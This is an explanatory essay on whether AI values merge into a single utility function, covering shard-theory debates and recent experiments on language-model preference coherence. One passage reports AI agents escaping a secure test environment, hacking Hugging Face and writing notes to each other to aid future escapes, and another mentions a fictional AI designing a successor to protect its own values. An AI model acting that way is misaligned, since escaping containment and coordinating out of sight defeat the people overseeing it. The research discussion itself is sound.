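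Soares argued in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make the system clever, developers would have to put it in environments that require thinking, and the rewards there would also strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the part that cared about diamonds might aim for glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds.

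He thought the plan would fail completely once the system began to reflect on its values, because the result depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts among them. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or that they needn't care about the people in front of them any more than about people in an abstract scenario. Someone may also greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel slightly uneasy about it. Although the enjoyment is stronger, it won't necessarily win when they think it over.

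Grace's view of reform is more reassuring. She expects reformed agents to look much like they did before, only less conflicted. If a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, she thinks it more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to start wanting red squares or a ride on a dolphin. That range has a middle to settle on, but in Soares's examples there is no obvious compromise between caring about everyone equally and caring only about people nearby. Grace's expectation is therefore most reasonable for conflicts about how much an agent wants something, and least reasonable for conflicts about which principle it should follow.

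Turner replied that Soares had looked at the wrong part of the plan. The relevant parts explained how the agent would keep its values from drifting and how its shards would reach a bargain, which Turner called a "values handshake". He argued that an agent still mainly motivated by diamonds when it became able to plan its own future would avoid plans that it knew would make it care about them less. This is a good answer if diamonds are already dominant at that point, but Soares's first two points were reasons to doubt that they would be, and the agent would protect whatever values it had, including any interest in glittering things.

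In December 2022 Turner added a note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* saying he wasn't trying to produce a diamond maximiser. He thought it would be extremely hard, and "anti-natural", to get an agent that settles on maximising a single familiar quantity. This considerably narrows his disagreement with Soares. Both expect many influences to survive the diamond training, but they differ over whether the result would be acceptable. The note is also consistent with what Turner later told Wei Dai, since a utility function can cover dogs, diamonds and many other things.

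If Soares is right, shard theory's account of how values form matters even if every capable agent ends up with one utility function. Two agents with the same shards could adopt different functions because they resolved conflicts between those shards in a different order or by a different rule. To predict an agent's final function, we would need to know what its values were before they merged and how it merged them.

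In a comment on Shah's essay, a reader suggested that if an AI system is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest, because it plans ahead and the other parts don't. Shah thought this sounded right but said a proof would have to assume something about the rest of the system. The planning part has no reason to remove a habit that never gets in its way, and a strong enough habit might prevent the planning part from acting at all.

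### What training would have to do

An agent must notice a conflict before it can reform itself, but training can change it even if it doesn't. The baby who keeps turning back and forth between juice and a friendly adult gets neither. Turner and Pope expected reinforcement to remove such dithering in general, so that the baby's various influences would come to produce a single plan.

Yudkowsky made a broader version of this argument in 2026, in a comment under Shah's 2018 essay. By Shah's reasoning, an agent caught in a money pump can be described as preferring histories with circular trades. Yudkowsky answered that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalise such behaviour, and that evolution does the same to animals. Training would "crush out" a strong preference for going round in circles, so it matters little that such a preference is logically possible.

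As evidence, Yudkowsky cited a break-in that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* also described models writing notes to one another to help with future escapes.

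One respondent agreed with much of this but said that it supplied a premise missing from the coherence theorems. An argument that advanced AI is dangerous first needs a reason to think the agent cares about outcomes, and then an argument about what very competent agents of that kind do. Shah's point was only that the first step needs its own support. The respondent accepted that training can provide that support, especially reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the system succeeded. The respondent strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought that no theorem guaranteed it.

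A third commenter objected to reserving the name "coherence arguments" for the theorems, because people have long used it for arguments like Yudkowsky's as well. That part of the dispute is about terminology. But Yudkowsky's argument relies on what training rewards, so the amount of merging it predicts among shards depends on the training.

The break-in shows that agents can pursue a result consistently through many steps, but it is much weaker evidence that they have a single ranking of outcomes across all the situations they work in. In a separate forum discussion, one writer argued that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds. Any process that carries out a long and complicated task has to aim all its actions at completing it, and the longer the task, the more the process resembles an agent with that task as its goal. A system could do this by pursuing one goal throughout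 a programming task and a quite different goal throughout the next conversation. The notes Platformer described are more suggestive, because a note for a future escape is useful only after the attempt in which a model writes it. But they don't show how the same models would rank outcomes in unrelated work.

Training can even create context-dependence. Suppose a developer trains the apple-and-cake agent in separate episodes, rewarding it for taking the apple in the kitchen and the cake at a party. Nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next. This training rewards the agent for having two different rankings and never gives it a reason to compare them.

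Reward puts direct pressure on the agent to merge its rankings only if training includes choices that connect the two places. Suppose that in one episode in a thousand, the agent has to pack food in the kitchen for a party, and packing an apple earns 1 point instead of 4. A bad packing habit then loses 3 points in those episodes, but only 0.003 points per episode on average. A habit of taking cake in the kitchen, which earns 2 points instead of 3, would lose a full point in every kitchen episode, so we should expect training to correct it much sooner. Training may still correct the packing habit eventually, or the agent may pack well anyway because it learned to plan ahead on other tasks.

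Richard Ngo describes another way learning could unify values, which he calls value systematisation. Someone might begin with many separate concerns for other people, such as comforting a friend or helping a lost child. Later they may come to see these as cases of a general principle, that other people's welfare matters, and start acting on it in situations where none of the original concerns was active. Ngo's example of the end point is a utilitarian, who tries to bring about as much welfare as possible overall.

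Unlike the bargain between dogs and diamonds, in which neither value did worse than before, this kind of merging can leave some values worse off. A general principle can override the concerns it grew out of, for instance if a committed utilitarian leaves a friend alone in hospital to raise money for strangers. Turner's safeguard would apply if the person foresaw this and rejected the principle. It might not apply if the principle grew gradually, because the person would never have considered the final result and decided whether to accept it.

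Ngo wants a continuous account that runs from simple habits to agents, which is why he complains that shard theorists skip this subject. Turner and Pope estimated that most shards are only as goal-directed as a bacterium or a thermostat. They also said that a shard is just a collection of smaller shards. Ngo thought the word "just" hid the interesting part, which is how combinations of simple habits become more goal-directed as they grow. He noted that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had described intelligence in a similar way.

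Another reader agreed that shard theory is missing a step in the middle. It starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have their own beliefs and desires and bargain with one another. The original puzzle was how a crude set of habits could become a rational agent, and the same puzzle now applies to each shard.

Turner accepted that there was a substantial gap. He said he had written about the question, including in his diamond essay and his exchange with Wei Dai, and had been writing pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect. He had also become discouraged by the reception of his theoretical work and turned to experiments, such as the study of the maze-solving network. Until someone fills the gap, we can't use shard theory to predict how quickly an agent's values would merge or which ones would dominate.

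### What competition would have to do

Training acts on one system at a time, whereas competition changes which systems survive or spread. Grace argues that inconsistency wastes effort. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places won't get as far in either direction as one of them would alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities may try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next.

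How much this matters depends on how quickly the losses accumulate. If a system loses 1% of its resources each month and a rival loses none, it will have about half as much as the rival after 69 months. A system that loses 1% only once every ten years will hardly fall behind. Competition would therefore merge many values into one only if it is close, the losses recur, and people copy or fund the more successful system instead of correcting the weaker one some other way.

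Competition also penalises only some inconsistencies. Grace suggests that it would push agents to be consistent in how they value resources that help them survive, such as money. It would therefore affect the price an agent pays for pantry apples, but not which food the agent prefers to eat in each place.

In the comments under Shah's essay, the person who had replied to Yudkowsky imagined a class of badly behaved teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They care a great deal about making share prices match their favourite funny numbers, and don't care about ending the term with fake money. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another commenter answered that these players would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded sensibly would then have the most influence on prices.

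Both are right about part of the example. If a single student wants to win, the market will soon reflect that student's trades, and the pranksters will lose their influence over it. But they will still want funny prices, and they will have lost only fake money. Losses can change what an agent values only if they affect whether the agent continues to operate or lead someone to retrain it.

A person can keep some values without giving up much of what else they want. In another forum discussion, a commenter described a person who wants to become very rich and also refuses to murder anyone. The refusal rarely gets in the way of making money. The commenter doubted that such a person would get better at making money by reflecting until they had priced a murder at exactly minus $28,034,771.91. A utility function would require some such price unless the person refused to accept any chance of committing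 murder, however small, but a competitor who had worked out a price would gain almost nothing from it.

Wei Dai worried that strong competition would leave AI systems no time for the careful process Turner described. They might have to adopt a crude utility function early, or build more competitive and riskier successors, just as people find it hard to stop their race to develop AI. They could then end up with a single utility function that their original values would have rejected on reflection.

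A system could also put off the decision. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast of AI development, an advanced system has many conflicting habits and can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It leaves the question open and designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for its designer. The designer's values still haven't merged, even though the successor protecting them has a single goal.

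### Whether one fixed goal is natural

DragonGod disputes the view that many values would merge into one utility function, arguing in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* that strongly coherent agents may be unnatural. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its final goals never change or, more precisely, if it decides much like an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value under one fixed utility function over states.

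The main evidence against merging is that neither humans nor any other known animals have merged their values into one. Evolution selected mammals for survival and reproduction, but it gave them fear, play, friendship and love, which they value for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as support for shard theory's claim that selection strengthens whatever influences on decisions happened to work in the past. On this view, people's values can change, and trying to avoid obvious waste affects those values without replacing them with a single ranking of outcomes.

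This evidence counts strongly against the idea that a selection process produces an agent whose goal is the thing selected for. It counts less strongly against merging, because an animal could value love and play for their own sake and still weigh them consistently against each other. Better evidence against merging is that people don't weigh their values consistently. Grace notes that humans still make Allais's choices and haven't become coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. But she cautions that computers have quickly learned to do things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer, and that some forces may have pushed humans away from coherence, since inconsistency could help social animals who benefit from hypocrisy.

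People also earn money, make influential friends and study to become capable, but to become consistent they might take a long holiday to think about what they really want, and some spend their whole lives on the search. One forum writer inferred that AI systems, too, would have to choose between learning about the world and examining themselves, since no system has unlimited computation. The same writer thought self-examination would be especially hard for learned systems, which acquire tangled habits long before they can reflect on them.

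A reply to this argument was that most effective people already act fairly consistently, because consistency only means not getting less of everything you want. A consistent person can want leisure as well as success. This standard is much weaker than DragonGod's, since someone can meet it in daily life without fixed goals or a single utility function over states. If *There are no coherence theorems* is right, even a perfectly unexploitable agent could lack a single utility function. AI Impacts likewise claims only that there will be some pressure towards coherence, provided that a system is already at least slightly goal-directed.

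DragonGod described the case against strong coherence as low-confidence speculation and asked for research on which environments and training objectives select for coherence, and how strongly. DragonGod also asked for demonstrations of systems becoming more coherent with longer training or greater size, and for researchers to look inside capable game-playing systems, such as AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, to see how coherent they are.

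## Tests of whether language models choose by one utility function

DragonGod had asked for evidence on whether AI systems become more coherent as they grow. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models do, and several later experiments were designed to check that claim.

### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, then calculated the percentage of times the model chose each option.

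They then fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies a little from one question to the next. If μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance, the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. An agent with an ordinary utility function would pick x every time, so this is a looser standard than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It treats any variation in the answers as noise in the utilities.

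Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting choices they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Capable models also gave firmer answers and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from tossing a coin for each pair. Unlike the 0-and-1 function, which fits any behaviour, the fitted function could have failed this test. The firm answers are weaker evidence that preferences are complete, because the prompt gave the models no way to say they had no preference.

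The researchers also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, a lottery's fitted utility was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. This held even for uncertain events such as an election, where the prompt gave no probabilities.

These results support the claim that a single ranking of outcomes, regardless of context, describes a model's choices. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so 500 averages and 500 variances are a short description that predicts many choices. But nearly all the questions came in one format. A single ranking of foods would also fit all of the apple-and-cake agent's answers if we questioned it only in the kitchen.

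In some checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the request and placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities hardly changed, so the rankings don't depend on the letters "A" and "B", but shard theorists wouldn't expect a typing error to activate a different value. Telling a model to answer as a particular politician made much more difference. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

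Another test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore carry over to some extent to a different way of asking, though both kinds of question are about what the model would choose.

To test the mechanistic claim, the researchers trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it read the outcome's description. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the internal activity contains information about utility, but not that the model uses it to choose.

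### When a model can decline to choose

The most widely discussed numbers in *Utility Engineering* were exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve to the utilities for each country, and calculated how many lives in one country were worth one life in another. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They noted that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

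Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries on two scales. One had four points, so the model had to lean towards one country, and the other added a midpoint for "No preference". GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, but it chose the midpoint for every pair on the five-point scale.

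Changing the answer options systematically changed GPT-4o's choices, so a ranking fitted to the four-point answers would not have predicted the five-point ones. It's less clear which answers show what GPT-4o values. Khan and colleagues think the model largely constructs its responses to suit the question. But GPT-4o may also have a slight leaning that shows only when it is forced to choose, and it may have learned in training to say that all lives are equal.

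A neutral option doesn't always matter this much. In the social bias tests of *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), adding one rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. Models that still gave a definite answer leaned much the same way as before. GPT-4o gave no definite answers about countries, so its preferences there couldn't be compared.

Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that a model can decline to choose by always giving the same letter. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. They concluded that the model expressed indifference by always answering "A", and averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better. But the same behavior could also reflect one of the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Adding a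 little to the $3,000 would help to distinguish the two, but the three amounts tested are too far apart for that.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models said they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with rankings inferred from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to abstract questions about these values, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding those answers made the two rankings agree much better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained.

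We would expect an agent with context-dependent values to answer "depends" if asked to rank honesty against privacy without being given a situation. A developer might also train a cautious assistant to give that answer to any moral question. The answers don't distinguish these explanations, but they show that a complete ranking can be a product of the forced-choice format.

### Contexts that change the choice

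Other experiments changed the situation as well as the answer options. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models, like people, choose more expensive products when a purchase is for pleasure. Every model was more likely to choose the premium option when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use, and the average model was more than twice as likely. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one had the largest effect, a 248% increase. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest, a 36% increase.

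Every model moved in the direction that people's behaviour had suggested in advance, so the effect was systematic. A critic of shard theory can answer that a luxury bought as a treat is a different outcome from the same luxury bought as a routine purchase. This is quite reasonable by Broome's test, since the occasion could affect how good the purchase is. The answer is harder to defend for the gift card, unless the card can be spent only on certain things.

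*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem in which an individual's interest conflicted with the group's. That reply is even less plausible here. The problem had two logically equivalent versions, one stressing the risk to the individual and the other stressing cooperation. Across 20 trials per model and version, the models chose option B 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second, though the size of the difference varied between model families. A utility function over the results of the vote can't explain such a reversal unless the options tie. The critic would have to count the wording as part of the outcome, but nothing in the problem makes it better to vote under one wording than the other.

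Khan and colleagues also found large shifts in a simulated hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models which letters they preferred. When the models had to give reasons before rating the letters, their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks changed substantially, with an effect of 0.770, while the effect for attitudes to hierarchy was only 0.015. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach made a significant difference on three of the six cultural dimensions. Nobody could have predicted which dimensions would shift, but the shifts were larger than chance would produce, so they weren't random in the statistical sense, despite the paper's title.

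Supporting shard theory takes more than this, because its defenders should be able to predict from the training data which cues will matter. The result about treats comes closest, since models learn from text written by people who spend more on treats. But that prediction came from research on human shoppers, and a critic of shard theory could have made it too.

The labels and order of options seem to matter mostly when a choice is close. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options over ten time horizons. When the horizon made the choice easy, most models gave nearly the same answers whether the options were labeled "a" and "b" or "x" and "y". In the middle range of horizons, several model families became less stable, and the order of the options mattered more. Similarly, in GPT-4o's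 answers about the car, an option's position determined the choice only when the model had no strong preference.

### Small improvements to an option

A ranking can predict most choices between very different outcomes and still mispredict choices between similar ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most attractive. People checked and revised the versions, and another model helped remove sets whose order was doubtful, which left 100 sets. The researchers then compared every version with the same 30 rival statements, 20 times each.

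A consistent chooser should pick a better version over a given rival at least as often as a worse one. Each model produced 3,000 sequences of seven results, one sequence for each set and rival. A sequence passed if the model's rate of choosing the version over the rival never fell as the version improved. On average, only 59.5% of a model's sequences passed. Scores ranged from 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

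Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A model might therefore prefer version five to version four, version four to the rival, and the rival to version five, which is the kind of cycle used in money pumps. This is compatible with the very low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because most triples drawn from 500 varied outcomes don't contain two versions of the same thing.

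A single small dip is enough to fail the test, but a model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the rival passes, because its results are a flat line of zeros. Opus 4.6's average results were notably flat, so part of its high score may come from ignoring the improvements. Overall, though, the models did respond to them. A statistical model given the version number assigned a higher probability to a randomly drawn win than to a randomly drawn loss 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the version numbers.

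Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence grows with a model's size. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the middle-sized one was the most coherent. They found that reasoning before answering improved coherence, although the full set of matched results is more mixed.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
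| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

How often the models failed depended on the subject. With reasoning on, they passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. If the models were just careless, we would expect more evenly spread failures. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. That would fit the view that different comparisons activate different influences, but the experiment doesn't identify those influences. A single ranking of outcomes approximates the models' choices well in some areas and poorly in others.

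### Consistent and random errors

If a model gives different answers to exactly the same question, neither a utility function nor a set of context-dependent values explains the difference, unless we count the random draw as part of the situation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They usually had a model attempt each task at least 30 times and used the formula

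error = bias² + variance

where bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts and variance is the part that changes. They call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose two models write programs, and both pass 60% of the checks on average. The first always fails the same four checks out of ten, so its error is 0.4, all of it bias. The second passes each check on 60% of its attempts. Its bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.4 = 60%. Hägele and colleagues compare consistent errors to pursuing the wrong goal and random errors to industrial accidents.

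One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. Harder tasks take longer, which partly explains this, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both random and systematic. As model size increased, the random share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.

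The random share of error can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, total error falls from 0.50 to 0.15, but the random share rises from 40% to 67%. So the result doesn't show that larger models behave more erratically overall, though it suggests that their remaining mistakes on hard tasks come less from steadily pursuing one wrong aim.

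This is only indirect evidence about utility functions, because the researchers measured errors against a correct answer, not against the model's own preferences. A model with a fixed goal of its own would look biased, and so would one whose goals changed predictably with the task. A model that picked one of several goals at random on each attempt would look noisy. The experiment measured how much of the error repeats when the task stays the same. To tell whether a model has one goal or many, we would also have to change the context and see whether the repeated error changed with it.

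### From answers to actions

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences a model shows in forced choices affect how well it works. They fitted utilities to seven models' answers about saving lives in different countries, religions and animal species, and about government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so these models passed the kind of test that Mazeika and colleagues had used.

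They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, technical incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in another. A panel of three other models judged the work without knowing which prompt had produced it. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt.

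| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, or not | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. So the utilities had no detectable effect on effort, which counts against the claim that they drive behaviour generally. But when the purpose of the work was harmful, the model did respond to it, usually by writing something worse. A shard theorist could say that an aversion to helping with harm was active while the model was writing, but a liking for one policy over another was not. Someone who doubts that models have values could say that the forced choices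 were only answers to questions, not evidence of values.

Preferences do seem to predict some other actions. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models kept working on a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive the money. These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, since a model might work longer for a cause it ranks highly without writing any better.

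Economic games provide a closer comparison because researchers can calculate the payoffs of a model's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a preference model to language models' answers to survey-like questions and used it to predict their choices in games. The comparison covered only the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, every language model earned more for itself than predicted from its answers. The effects on the other player and on the environment varied.

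Random error would have pushed the payoffs in both directions, so moving from questions to games changed the choices systematically. A single utility function over payoffs, fitted to the questions, doesn't predict the choices in the games. As usual, the critic can add a term for being in a game, and here one term that gives more weight to the model's own money might explain much of the change.

### Changing a preference inside the model

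Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, changed models' internal activity as well as probing it. They asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose which of two tasks to carry out, with the tasks drawn from a set of 6,000 that included mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the model's activity. In Gemma, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the fitted utilities. The probe defines a direction in the model's activity, which they call the preference vector.

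They then tested whether the vector tracks changes in what the model prefers. Gemma's score on this vector was normally 4.52 higher for benign tasks than for harmful ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. A probe trained on a separate system that only encodes the content of text didn't reverse, so the change probably didn't just reflect the words in the prompt. Adding "you adore cheese" to a prompt also shifted the scores of tasks about cheese, in line with the model's new choices.

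Finally, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activity while the model read one task and subtracted it while the model read the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push in its favour. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. When they changed the activity for only one of two benign tasks, pushing against that task worked well but pushing in its favour helped only slightly. They think this may be because most ordinary tasks already score close to the maximum. The maze network's cheese vector was similarly one-sided.

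This is the strongest evidence in these studies for something like a utility inside a language model. The quantity covers many kinds of task, and changing it changes the choice, so it meets much of the standard for a mechanism that the scoring machine met. The vector might represent obedience to the prompt, but steering could also make the model choose tasks that went against its persona.

However, the same quantity can rank the same tasks differently under different personas. The vector trained on the default assistant also steered the choices of six other characters, changing the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average. Its scores correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's utilities, although those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The transfer was only partial, and the researchers found no clear set of underlying preferences that all the personas shared.

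The critics were right to expect a common scale that causes choices, and shard theorists were right that the ranking on it changes with the context. Gilg and colleagues' model seems to score options differently depending on the character it is playing, so it has neither the single fixed ranking that shard theorists deny nor a collection of separate triggers.

The packing example suggests a test of whether there is also one ranking across personas. Researchers could have the assistant choose a task for the evil character to carry out later. If the model used one function with a term for the persona, it would pick the task that suits the evil character. If only the current persona's ranking counted, it would pick a benign task and then try to swap it once in character.
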